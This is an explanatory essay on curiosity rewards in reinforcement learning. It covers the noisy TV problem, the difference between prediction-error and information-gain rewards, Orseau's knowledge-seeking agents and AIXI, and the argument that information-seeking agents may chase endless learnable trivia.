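# Whether greater capability stops information-seeking agents from chasing noise and trivia

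## Curiosity rewards, noise and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, the agent generates part of the reward itself, either for meeting things its model of the environment failed to predict or for learning something from them.

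The best-known failure of such rewards is the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent earns reward whenever it predicts the next observation badly, and its world contains a television showing static. The agent can never learn to predict the next frame, so it keeps earning reward by watching the screen and explores nothing else. Any endless source of unpredictable observations, such as repeated coin tosses, has the same effect.

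### Why designers use curiosity rewards

It is hard to train an agent on task rewards alone because many tasks give no feedback until they are nearly done. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes external rewards in many real-world settings as "extremely sparse or missing altogether", which leaves the agent to reach the goal by accident. A standard test case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, it was the only game on which DQN, an influential early game-playing agent, got 0% of the average human score.

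In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With a curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the maze's reward every time.

The curiosity reward in that experiment was a prediction-error reward: a reward for observations that the agent's model predicted badly. The agent trains a model that gives a probability to each possible next observation, based on the current observation and the chosen action. Its reward is then

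reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

This quantity is the surprisal of the observation, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, an outcome with probability one eighth has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. In practice, Burda and colleagues used a simpler substitute. A neural network reduced each observation to a list of features, and they took the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

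The method works because a model usually errs most where it has trained least, so high error suggests that a situation is unfamiliar. One version of the agent, trained without access to the score, outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of 48 Atari games. Another run got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suspect that the games' design partly explains these results, since designers lay out games to lead players from one novelty to the next.

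### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues then tested the thought experiment by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still came to reach the goal reliably when the experiment ran long enough. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz in *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that the agent could leave the screen when its surroundings were more interesting than the next channel. So real agents are less prone to getting stuck than the one in the thought experiment, at least when other rewards compete with the television.

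A better predictive model would not have solved the problem. If the environment is random, an agent with a perfect model still expects a reward equal to the entropy of the next observation, which is the average surprisal of its possible outcomes. Under this reward, improving the model makes the television more attractive relative to the rest of the maze, because it reduces the reward from everything predictable and leaves the reward from static unchanged.

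Randomness is one of several things that can keep prediction error high. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the pattern.
- The training procedure fails to find the best model available.

More data removes the first of these errors, which is the one a designer wants to reward. The others can hold an agent in place for as long as they last. They also occur in settings that look nothing like a television. In OpenAI's runs of Montezuma's Revenge, the controller sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the current one, a common safeguard against memorised play. This alone made the passage from one room to the next unpredictable.

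### Information gain

The other main reward pays for learning. Information gain is how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs, measured in bits from prior to posterior. The prior is the probability that the agent gave to each hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

information gain = Σ posterior(h) × log₂( posterior(h) / prior(h) )

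The sum runs over all hypotheses h. For each one, the logarithm is the number of times its probability has doubled, with halvings counted as negative, and the formula averages these numbers, weighted by the new probabilities. An observation that singles out one of two equally likely hypotheses yields 1 bit, and one that singles out one of eight yields 3 bits. An observation that leaves every probability unchanged yields zero, however surprising it was.

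An agent can gain information while becoming less certain. If it was 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and falls back to 50%, the formula gives about 0.74 bits because its beliefs have moved. But *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the mathematics of choosing experiments, explains that the *expected* information gain equals the expected fall in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs.

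The same quantity can be computed from the side of the data, and this is what separates noise from ignorance. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, implies that

posterior(h) / prior(h) = p(y | h) / p(y)

where y is the outcome, p(y | h) its probability if h is true, and p(y) its probability averaged over all the agent's hypotheses. Taking logarithms and averaging over outcomes and hypotheses turns the left side into the expected information gain. The right side becomes the entropy of the outcome as the agent sees it, minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis. Rearranged:

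total predictive entropy = mutual information between outcome and model + expected entropy given the model

Mutual information is another name for the expected information gain, and "model" here means whichever hypothesis is true. The mutual information term is the reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with data. The last term is the irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which remains under a given model however much data arrives.

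Two coins illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. The agent knows that the first coin is fair, but it knows nothing about the bias of the second and treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Next toss | Total entropy | Information gain expected | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Coin of unknown bias, first toss | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
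| The same coin after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0.993 bits |

In every row the agent gives heads a probability of one half, so a prediction-error reward averages 1 bit per toss for both coins. Information gain differs between them. A toss of the fair coin yields none, because no outcome would change the agent's beliefs about that coin. The first toss of the unknown coin yields 0.28 bits whichever way it lands. The other 0.72 bits is the average entropy of all the coins it might be, which is below 1 because many of them are biased (a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits). After a hundred evenly split tosses, the agent has little left to learn about the unknown coin, so another toss yields almost no information.

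The identity is exact, but an agent observes only its total error, not the two terms separately. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, show this with a similar formula for squared error, which splits into noise, bias (the model being wrong on average) and variance (how much its predictions depend on the data it happened to see). They argue that a curious agent should seek out high variance, but the total can be large because of noise or bias. Estimating the reducible part directly would be ideal, but they call this an unsolved problem for high-dimensional observations such as images. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, because most existing methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data to filter out noise. Prediction-error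 rewards also remain in use. Most such methods learn deterministic models, which *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) identifies as a limit on how well they scale to random environments.

### Where the ideas came from

Information gain is older than curiosity-driven agents. In 1956 the statistician Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to derive a measure of the information an experiment provides. Lindley meant it for experiments done to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) credits Lindley's paper as the first to measure the yield of an experiment this way in a Bayesian setting.

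The noise problem appeared almost as soon as researchers built curious agents. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding a controller for mismatches between its model's predictions and reality. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, then pointed out that in a random environment such a controller will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable". The paper proposed rewarding improvement in the model's reliability instead of error. In a test world of 100 states, with partly random and partly fixed reactions, the model's error on the fixed part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Researchers now call this kind of reward "learning progress". Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, distinguish it from the closely related idea of information gain.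 They describe learning progress as improvement on some chosen measure of performance, and information gain as a shift in beliefs.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, brought information gain into reinforcement learning as a reward. In their small test world, nine states behaved predictably, while any action in the tenth sent the agent to one of the ten states at random. The agent learned to head for the random state as fast as it could. This was the right choice because the odds of each outcome were unknown and the agent could learn them by counting. Unlike a reward that keeps an agent stuck at a television, this one shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of visits. In a larger version with 100 states, the agent came within half a percent of the environment's full information content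 in 26 million steps, while random exploration took 1.6 billion. An information-gain reward can therefore still draw an agent to noise, but the reward fades as the agent learns the noise's statistics.

Later authors usually cite Burda and colleagues (2018) for the name "noisy TV", although the maze study from that year already calls it a common thought experiment.

### The dispute, and what "capable" means in it

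One side of the dispute holds that a capable Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds and updates them correctly, gets no lasting reward from noise, so greater capability solves the problem. The other side replies that such an agent just switches from noise to learnable trivia, an endless supply of facts, mazes and puzzles that explain little else and serve no further purpose.

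Both sides speak of capability, and the word covers at least three things that need not pull in the same direction.

**Better inference** means drawing more accurate conclusions from the same observations. An agent rewarded for prediction error will still be drawn to static, because the static's entropy remains even under a perfect model. Better inference helps much more when the reward is information gain, and the proofs about ideal agents depend on it. Poor inference can also create a noisy TV in a world without randomness. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, too narrow a class of models or a partial view of the environment can each make a predictable process look unpredictable and trap the agent in the same way.

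**More computation** changes what looks like noise to an agent. The output of a pseudorandom number generator looks like noise until the agent has enough computing time to find the short program that generates it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber formalize this with the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data within a fixed number of steps. Allowing more steps can reduce that length but never increase it. An agent with a larger computing budget therefore gets stuck on fewer sources that only appear random. It can also find more patterns, though possibly none of them worth learning.

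**More power over the environment** can make an agent more likely to chase noise, as with the television in the maze. One of the agents in that experiment judged its surroundings through features chosen to help a network work out, from two successive observations, which action the agent had just taken. Such features tend to drop whatever the agent cannot affect, so in principle they can filter out a television playing by itself across the room. The filter fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then change the picture. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call such sources of noise action-dependent, and they designed their own agent, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from its reward, with these sources in mind. An agent with enough power can also build a television, or a maze to solve, instead of having to find one.

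## The case that a capable Bayesian agent loses interest in noise

The best argument that greater capability stops agents from chasing noise comes from the theory of ideal agents, which works out what a perfect reasoner would do with unlimited computation. Its central model is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs. AIXI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It has two weaknesses as an explorer. Somebody has to supply the reward, and AIXI can settle on a poor course of action because it expects further exploration to reduce its total reward.

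*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed a variant of AIXI that needs no external reward and aims only to explore its world. That agent worked in worlds without randomness. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) changed the reward so that the agent could handle random worlds too. Comparing the two versions shows where noise gets into a curiosity reward and what removes it.

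### The 2011 agent: reward for improbable observations

Let w(h) be the probability that the agent currently gives to hypothesis h, where each hypothesis is a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. The agent predicts the next observation y by averaging over its hypotheses:

ξ(y) = Σ w(h) × p(y | h)

This average is called the mixture and is usually written ξ. Orseau's agent earns more reward for observations to which the mixture assigned lower probability. One version of this knowledge-seeking agent (KSA), Shannon-KSA, receives a reward of −log₂ ξ(y). Another, Square-KSA, receives −ξ(y).

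The Shannon reward is the prediction-error reward that keeps an agent in front of a television. Orseau could use it safely because every hypothesis in the 2011 setting is deterministic: given the agent's actions, it predicts exactly one observation. Each p(y | h) is then either 0 or 1, and ξ(y) is the total probability of the hypotheses that predicted y. When y arrives, the hypotheses that predicted something else drop to zero, and the probabilities of the survivors all grow by the same factor, 1/ξ(y). The information gain is therefore

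log₂( 1 / ξ(y) ) = −log₂ ξ(y)

which is the surprisal. In a deterministic setting, being surprised and learning something are the same event, measured by the same number.

Suppose the agent knows that it is in one of eight equally likely mazes, two of which have a wall straight ahead. If it sees a wall, the surprisal is 2 bits and two candidates remain. If it sees an opening, the surprisal is about 0.4 bits and six candidates remain. However the search goes, the agent collects 3 bits in total by the time it has identified the maze. After that it predicts every observation with certainty and collects no more.

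If the maze also has a tile that shows one of 256 symbols at random, and all eight hypotheses agree about this, then each symbol has probability 1/256 and looking at the tile gives a reward of 8 bits per step. A single look gives more reward than identifying the whole maze, and the reward never shrinks. But no symbol favours one maze over another, so the agent's beliefs do not change.

The problem is that ξ(y) combines reducible and irreducible uncertainty in a single number. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, labels the factor w(h) "uncertainty" and the factor p(y | h) "noise". A reward that depends only on ξ(y) does not separate the two. Orseau acknowledged this flaw in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, saying that the 2011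 agent could take noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

### The 2013 agent: reward for changes in belief

The 2013 agent, KL-KSA, takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its reward is information gain. The agent chooses the policy, meaning the rule for picking actions, with the highest expected information gain over the future it considers. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies the survey, derives the expected gain from a step as

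expected gain = Σ w(h) × KL(h ‖ ξ)

where

KL(h ‖ ξ) = Σ p(y | h) × log₂( p(y | h) / ξ(y) )

The second formula compares a forecaster who knows h with one who has only the mixture ξ, in a world where h is true. KL(h ‖ ξ) is how much greater the second forecaster's surprisal is on average, in bits. The first formula averages this difference over the hypotheses, weighting each by the probability the agent assigns to it. An action therefore has value to the extent that plausible hypotheses predict different results for it.

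For the random tile, every hypothesis gives each symbol a probability of 1/256, and so does the mixture. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 1, the logarithm is 0, and looking at the tile has no value. An agent that already knows the odds has no reason to look even once.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of several kinds of built-in motivation, writes the same objective as the mutual information between future observations and the parameters of the environment. It traces the idea to Storck and colleagues' 1995 agent. Orseau and colleagues made the idea more general. Storck's agent learned the transition probabilities of a small world whose states it could observe, while KL-KSA can work with any countable collection of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. The most ambitious choice is the collection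 of all computable environments, including random ones, with a prior that, like AIXI's, favors short programs.

### What Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove

Their paper establishes three properties of the agent.

**KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.** *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually learns the value of its own policy but generally not the results of the alternatives. If it wrongly believes that a door leads to disaster, it never opens the door and so never corrects the belief. KL-KSA, however, has a reason to open the door if its hypotheses disagree about what lies behind it. It can leave a door closed in the long run only if opening it would teach it little.

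An agent can predict well while still assigning a little probability to some rival hypotheses, so it does not need to settle on a single one. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can count against it, and there is always a version with a later date.

**It does not count noise as information.** This follows from the definition, as with the random tile.

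**It avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.** A trap is a situation in which the agent's actions have no effect on what it sees. An agent rewarded for accurate prediction might jump into one on purpose, since its predictions would then be perfect. Orseau raised this possibility in the MIRI interview and said that the knowledge-seeking agent gives such actions no value. Inside a trap, all its hypotheses make the same predictions, so it has nothing more to learn. The agent avoids only traps that it has some reason to suspect. If it thinks a trap is very unlikely and expects to learn a great deal by going ahead, the same calculation can lead it to take the risk.

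These results assume that the agent gives the true environment a prior probability above zero and computes its Bayesian updates and plans exactly.

### Why the total reward has a limit

The argument against lasting noise addiction applies to more than the random tile. Under certain conditions, the total information the agent can ever expect to gain from all sources has an upper limit, which it can calculate before its first observation.

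Start with one environment, m, and suppose it is the true one. Take any sequence of observations, of any length, and any policy. The mixture's probability for the sequence is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms belongs to m. The whole sum is at least as large as that one term:

ξ(sequence) ≥ w(m) × p(sequence | m)

where w(m) is the prior probability of m. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

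log₂( p(sequence | m) / ξ(sequence) ) ≤ log₂( 1 / w(m) )

This holds for every sequence, so it holds on average, and the average of the left side is KL(m ‖ ξ) over the whole sequence. Hence

KL(m ‖ ξ) ≤ log₂( 1 / w(m) )

By Bayes' rule, the ratio on the left is also the factor by which the probability of the true hypothesis has grown. This growth is bounded because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the agent starts by giving the truth a probability of one in a thousand, that probability can grow at most a thousandfold, or about 10 bits.

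The agent does not know which environment is true, so it has to average over all of them. Doing this on both sides gives

total expected gain = Σ w(h) × KL(h ‖ ξ) ≤ Σ w(h) × log₂( 1 / w(h) )

The right side is the entropy of the prior, which is 3 bits for the eight equally likely mazes. Adding one random tile or a thousand leaves the limit at 3 bits, as long as the agent knows how the tiles behave.

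The limit also restricts how long anything can keep the agent interested. If the prior has an entropy of 1,000 bits, the agent can expect at most 100,000 steps that each offer at least 0.01 bits, because more would exceed the total. A prediction-error reward has no such limit. The tile with 256 symbols gives a reward of 8 bits on every step indefinitely, which adds up to 800,000 bits over the same 100,000 steps.

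The limit of log₂(1/w(m)) bits applies only to the growth in the probability of the truth, but the agent also earns reward when its beliefs move from one false hypothesis to another. In a world the agent thought unlikely, its actual reward can therefore exceed both log₂(1/w(m)) and the entropy of the prior. The mixture gives every sequence at least w(m) times its true probability, so the agent's expected total reward is still at most the entropy divided by w(m), which is finite if the entropy is.

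### Priors with infinite entropy

The condition of finite entropy fails for AIXI, the most ambitious case. AIXI's prior gives environment h a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(h), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates h. The total probability of programs of a given length falls so slowly as length increases that the average length is infinite. The prior's entropy is therefore also infinite, so it no longer limits the total expected information gain.

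The bound for a single true environment still holds. With this prior, log₂(1/w(m)) is K(m) bits, up to a constant. If a million-bit program can simulate the world, the agent's total disadvantage against a forecaster who knows the truth is at most about a million bits, even over an unlimited future. So the agent's predictions still become good. But the comparison of plans fails, because over an endless future more than one plan may be expected to yield infinite information.

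There are two standard repairs. One is to count information only up to a finite horizon, or to discount later gains so that the sum converges. Leike and Hutter give their agents a finite lifetime, which may depend on the current time step. The other is to use a prior that falls off faster. Replacing 2^(−K(h)) with 2^(−1.01 × K(h)) is enough to make the entropy finite. Orseau and colleagues define KL-KSA for any prior over a countable class, so their definition allows such a prior.

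A prior with finite entropy supports the stronger conclusion because it restores the limit on everything the agent can expect to learn. A finite horizon only limits how much the agent takes into account at one time. If the horizon moves forward with the agent, new information can keep coming into view, and the total over the agent's existence may be infinite. An ideal agent with the broadest prior therefore ignores known noise, but the proof that it must eventually run out of things to learn no longer applies.

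### A coin of unknown bias

A coin whose odds the agent does not know is a useful test, because it is a source of noise that the agent has a good reason to watch at first. Suppose again that the agent considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected information from n flips is again a difference between two entropies:

I(n) = log₂(n + 1) + average of log₂ C(n, k) − 0.72 × n

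The first two terms together give the entropy of the results as the agent sees them. Under this prior, every number of heads k from 0 to n is equally likely, which contributes log₂(n + 1). C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k heads can occur among n flips, and the average is over all values of k. The last term is the irreducible part.

For large n, the formula is very close to ½ log₂ n − 0.6, so the nth flip adds about 0.72/n bits. The table's surprisal column lists the prediction-error reward for the same flips.

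| Flips | Expected information from the last flip | Expected information from all flips | Expected surprisal from all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.06 bits | 1.2 bits | 8.4 bits |
| 100 | 0.007 bits | 2.7 bits | 75 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 bits | 4.4 bits | 726 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 bits | 9.4 bits | about 721,000 bits |

After 1,000 flips, the information-seeking agent has collected about 4.4 bits, and the prediction-error agent has collected more than 160 times as much. The gap keeps widening because the information-seeking agent learns less and less from each flip. The error in its estimate of the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flips, so it needs four times as many flips to halve the error and gain one more bit. The prediction-error agent is rewarded for surprisal, which levels off at the entropy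 of the coin and reaches zero only if the coin always lands the same way.

An agent with other things to investigate will therefore leave the coin quickly. After 100 flips, any experiment expected to yield a hundredth of a bit is a better use of the next step than another flip. In the MIRI interview, while the 2013 paper was still in preparation, Orseau predicted that the new agent would probably leave a source of information after a while, explore elsewhere and perhaps come back later.

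The coin also shows two limits of the argument. The biases from 0 to 1 form a continuous, uncountable range, and a uniform prior over them has no finite budget in the sense used above. The total information grows without bound, although a trillion flips would yield only about 19 bits. If the agent considers only the 101 biases that are whole percentages, the total can never exceed log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

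The other limit is that the agent still expects to gain a tiny amount of information from each flip, so it doesn't lose interest completely. If information is its only goal and it has nothing better to learn, it will keep flipping the coin for a millionth of a bit at a time.

Giving the agent a second goal can prevent this. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent Lattimore designed by adding bursts of information-seeking to AIXI. BayesExp explores when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pursues ordinary reward. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never stops exploring permanently, but if it falls slowly enough, the fraction of time the agent spends exploring tends to zero. This is probably the clearest theoretical example of an agent that becomes less curious over time, but it depends on the agent also having a reward to pursue.

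### The noise trap in a gridworld

Aslanides tested these agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs small versions of AIXI and its relatives in a web browser. The worlds are grids in which the agent can sense only whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting position emits random observations from an alphabet so large that each one is very improbable. The Shannon and Square agents stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. Aslanides shows the result as a graph, without scores.

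In a second experiment, the noise was part of an ordinary task. A 10 × 10 grid contained one dispenser, a tile that gave a reward with probability 0.75 each time step. The knowledge-seeking agents did not value the reward, but its random arrival was a source of noise. Each agent had 200 steps, and Aslanides scored it by the share of reachable tiles it visited, averaged over 50 runs.

The experiment used two sets of hypotheses. In the narrow set, the agent knew the layout of the maze and the odds of the dispenser, and had to learn only where the dispenser was. In the broad set, it had to learn about every tile separately.

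| Agent | Explored, narrow hypotheses | Explored, broad hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% (± 20.6) | 98.8% (± 0.9) |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% (± 27.4) | 86.9% (± 7.8) |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% (± 29.6) | 72.7% (± 10.0) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across runs. KL-KSA did best under both conditions, but the results under the narrow set are weak evidence that it explores more intelligently. The dispenser could be in at most 100 places, so the agent had at most 6.6 bits to learn, and it had learned them all once it found the dispenser. Every action, including watching the noise, then had no value to it, so it broke the tie by moving at random. The other two agents stayed on the dispenser to watch the noise. Aslanides attributes KL-KSA's lead at least partly to this random walk.

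The broad set is a better test because finding the dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles. KL-KSA had explored more than 90% of the grid on average after 100 steps. Its lead over Shannon-KSA probably exaggerates the effect of noise, because Shannon-KSA also had a planning problem. The planning method needs an upper limit on reward, and Shannon-KSA's reward has none, so Aslanides had to pick one arbitrarily. As a result, the agent planned badly and tended to chase vanishingly unlikely events. Square-KSA avoids this problem because its reward is bounded, so its gap of 12 percentage points to KL-KSA is the fairer measure of the effect of noise.

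The experiments used small worlds and a planner that looks only six steps ahead, and one result remains unexplained. Under the narrow hypotheses, both noise-seeking agents collected more reward from the dispenser than a version of AIXI built to seek that reward. Staying stuck on the noise happened to be the best way to earn reward in this grid, but the reward-seeking agent should have done at least as well. Aslanides considered a planning quirk and a programming error and found neither plausible. The experiments illustrate the theory's mechanism well, but they are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

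### What the argument requires and what it leaves open

If the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment, w(m) is zero and the bound log₂(1/w(m)) is infinite. A process that none of the hypotheses describes may look informative for as long as the agent watches it. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, so this is a much smaller problem for AIXI than for any agent we can build.

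Exact inference is just as demanding. Aslanides and colleagues calculate that a 6 × 6 grid with only two types of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store in memory. Planning is also slower for KL-KSA than for an ordinary Bayesian agent. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, because the agent recomputes the entropy of its beliefs at every simulated step.

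For the full set of computable environments, no program can calculate the best action and signal that it has finished. Leike and Hutter prove the weaker result that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. Better inference and more computation move a real agent closer to the ideal. The theorems describe how the ideal agent would behave, but not how quickly noise-chasing declines as a real agent improves.

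Even for an ideal agent, the result concerns only how much there is to learn, which can be enormous while still being finite. A printed table of a million random digits is noise to someone who has not read it, but an agent can learn the digits because they are fixed. If it starts with no idea what they are, the table offers 3.3 million bits of information. A law of nature that takes 1,000 bits to single out among its rivals offers only 1,000, even though it may help to predict everything else the agent ever sees and the table predicts only itself. Information gain measures the bits needed to identify the law or the digits, regardless of how useful they are to the agent afterwards.

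The survey by Aslanides and colleagues contains a small example of this indifference. In one run with the broad hypotheses, KL-KSA stumbled on the reward dispenser early, ignored it and went on exploring. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze but was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, by refining its estimate of how likely each one was to hold a dispenser.

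## The case that learnable trivia never runs out

An agent that ignores noise still has to choose among all the things it could learn, and most of them explain nothing else. The reply to the theory of ideal agents starts from this fact. It has three premises:

1. Information gain counts bits and takes no account of what the bits are about.
2. The world holds vastly more arbitrary facts than laws, and an agent with enough power can add more.
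3. An agent that maximises information gain goes wherever it can collect the most bits for its effort.

If all three are true, such an agent spends most of its effort on arbitrary facts. A fact is arbitrary if nobody could work it out from other facts and it doesn't help predict anything else, like one digit in a table of random numbers.

The premise about counting bits follows from the formula, which contains only probabilities. Suppose an agent knows that one of two drugs cures a disease, thinks each equally likely, and can run a trial that shows which one does. It also knows that a lost button is in one of two drawers, again with equal odds. The trial yields 1 bit, and so does opening a drawer. Greater capability doesn't change this. Aslanides and colleagues note that knowledge-seeking agents differ from an ordinary reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in their utility functions. Better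 inference therefore helps them collect bits without changing which bits they prefer.

The premise that learnable trivia is abundant is true almost by definition. A short law can cover many cases, but arbitrary facts, like the table of a million random digits, can't be stated more briefly than by listing them.

The remaining premise needs more care because it depends on the resources required to gain each bit. Whatever those resources are, an observation can't yield more information on average than its own entropy. A reading with two possible results therefore yields at most 1 bit on average, however profound the question behind it.

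### A file of unread random bits

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin 1,000 times, stored the results in a file and sealed it. The agent knows this but has not read the file. All 2^1000 possible files are equally likely, so the agent's uncertainty about the contents is exactly 1,000 bits.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the fall in entropy. By this definition, the agent gains exactly 1 bit per reading, because each bit it reads rules out half the remaining possible files. It gains 1,000 bits in total, whatever the file contains.

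Tosses of the coin of unknown bias earned less and less reward, because they were all evidence about one number, the bias. The file has no pattern, so no bit helps to predict another, and learning the last bit earns as much reward as learning the first.

While the agent is reading, the file looks just like a live coin known to be fair, which yields nothing. But the file's contents are fixed, so the agent can use what it has read to predict a second reading perfectly, and that reading yields zero bits. The agent will therefore eventually finish with the file and need another.

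### Random mazes and where the next one comes from

The arithmetic is similar for a maze, though a maze looks more like a worthwhile task. A grid of 10 × 10 cells has 180 places where a wall could stand between two neighbouring cells. A "perfect" maze on this grid, in which exactly one route connects any two cells, always has 99 openings and 81 walls.

Mathematicians call this pattern of openings a spanning tree of the grid. OEIS's *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the count for n × n cells as

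mazes(n) = (2^(n² − 1) / n²) × Π (2 − cos(πi/n) − cos(πj/n))

The product runs over all i and j from 0 to n − 1, except i = j = 0. A 2 × 2 grid is easy to check. It has four places for a wall, and a perfect maze fills exactly one of them, so there are four mazes. The factors in the product are 1, 1 and 2, so the formula also gives (8/4) × 2 = 4.

A 10 × 10 grid has about 5.7 × 10^42 possible mazes. If every maze is equally likely, learning the layout yields log₂(5.7 × 10^42), or about 142 bits. This is less than the 180 bits that 180 independent walls would yield, because the agent can infer some walls from others using the rule against loops and sealed areas. A 100 × 100 maze holds about 16,600 bits, by OEIS's growth formula.

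After mapping one maze, the agent can ask for a new one. Whether exploring the new maze yields another 142 bits depends on what the agent's hypotheses are about. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* defines the knowledge-seeking agent's gain as information about the parameters that specify an environment. Suppose a machine draws a fresh maze at random whenever the agent presses a button, and the agent knows exactly how the machine works. The parameters describe the machine, and each layout is one of its outputs. Every remaining hypothesis gives a particular layout the same probability, as with the random tile, so exploring the new maze yields no information about the parameters. The maze therefore counts as noise under this definition, even though the agent could map it and then predict every turn.

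If the agent doesn't yet know how the machine builds mazes, such as whether it tends to make long corridors, the first few mazes provide information about this. Later mazes provide less and less, as happened with the coin of unknown bias.

Suppose instead that somebody built 1,000 mazes in 1,000 rooms before the agent arrived, and that the agent's hypotheses specify the contents of every room. The rooms hold 142,000 bits in total, and the agent has a reason to explore every one because each maze helps it tell which possible world it is in. The agent can earn the same reward from the machine if the designer counts information about the current state of the world as well as about its rules. Each press of the button then creates another 142 bits for the agent to learn, for as long as the machine keeps working.

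A designer could cut off this supply by rewarding the agent only for learning rules, but that would remove much useful learning too. An agent that already knew how common every disease is, and what symptoms each one causes, would earn nothing for diagnosing the next patient, because the patient's illness is one more output of a known generator. A designer who wants the agent to care about the patient has to reward learning about states, and then the agent also earns reward for learning the state of each new maze. An agent that can build its own puzzles could keep earning this reward without the machine.

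### The trivial truths problem in philosophy

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have argued about the same difficulty without reference to machines. Many hold a position called veritism, which says that true belief is the only thing with basic value from a purely intellectual point of view. The standard objection is that some truths seem worthless. The stock example, often associated with the philosopher Ernest Sosa, is the number of grains of sand on a beach. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, remarks that no sensible person would want this truth even if it took no effort to get.

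*Truth and epistemology*, summarising a discussion by Jeremy Fantl, describes the dilemma that seems to drive Sosa's work. A theory should explain why truth matters so much when we judge beliefs and guide our thinking, without implying that anyone has a duty to learn the first phone number on page 356 of the directory.

Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, attributes to Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch the view that every truth has a little value, and that we ignore trivia because other things compete for our limited time. Grimm imagines 53 motes of dust on a library desk and asks why nobody bothers to count them. Lack of time can't be the whole answer, Grimm argues, because the task would be no more worthwhile for someone immortal. An agent rewarded only for information gain is in effect built on Kvanvig and Lynch's view, but without the competing demands. If the motes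 are the best remaining source of information, it will count them.

Information gain does exclude trivia that follows logically from what an agent already knows. Grimm points out that anybody can produce endless truths by joining beliefs they already hold with "and", or by adding "or" and a random claim. A Bayesian agent gains zero bits from these. The same goes for simple sums, at least for an ideal reasoner that sees all the consequences of its beliefs. But facts about dust or entries in a phone book can still yield information.

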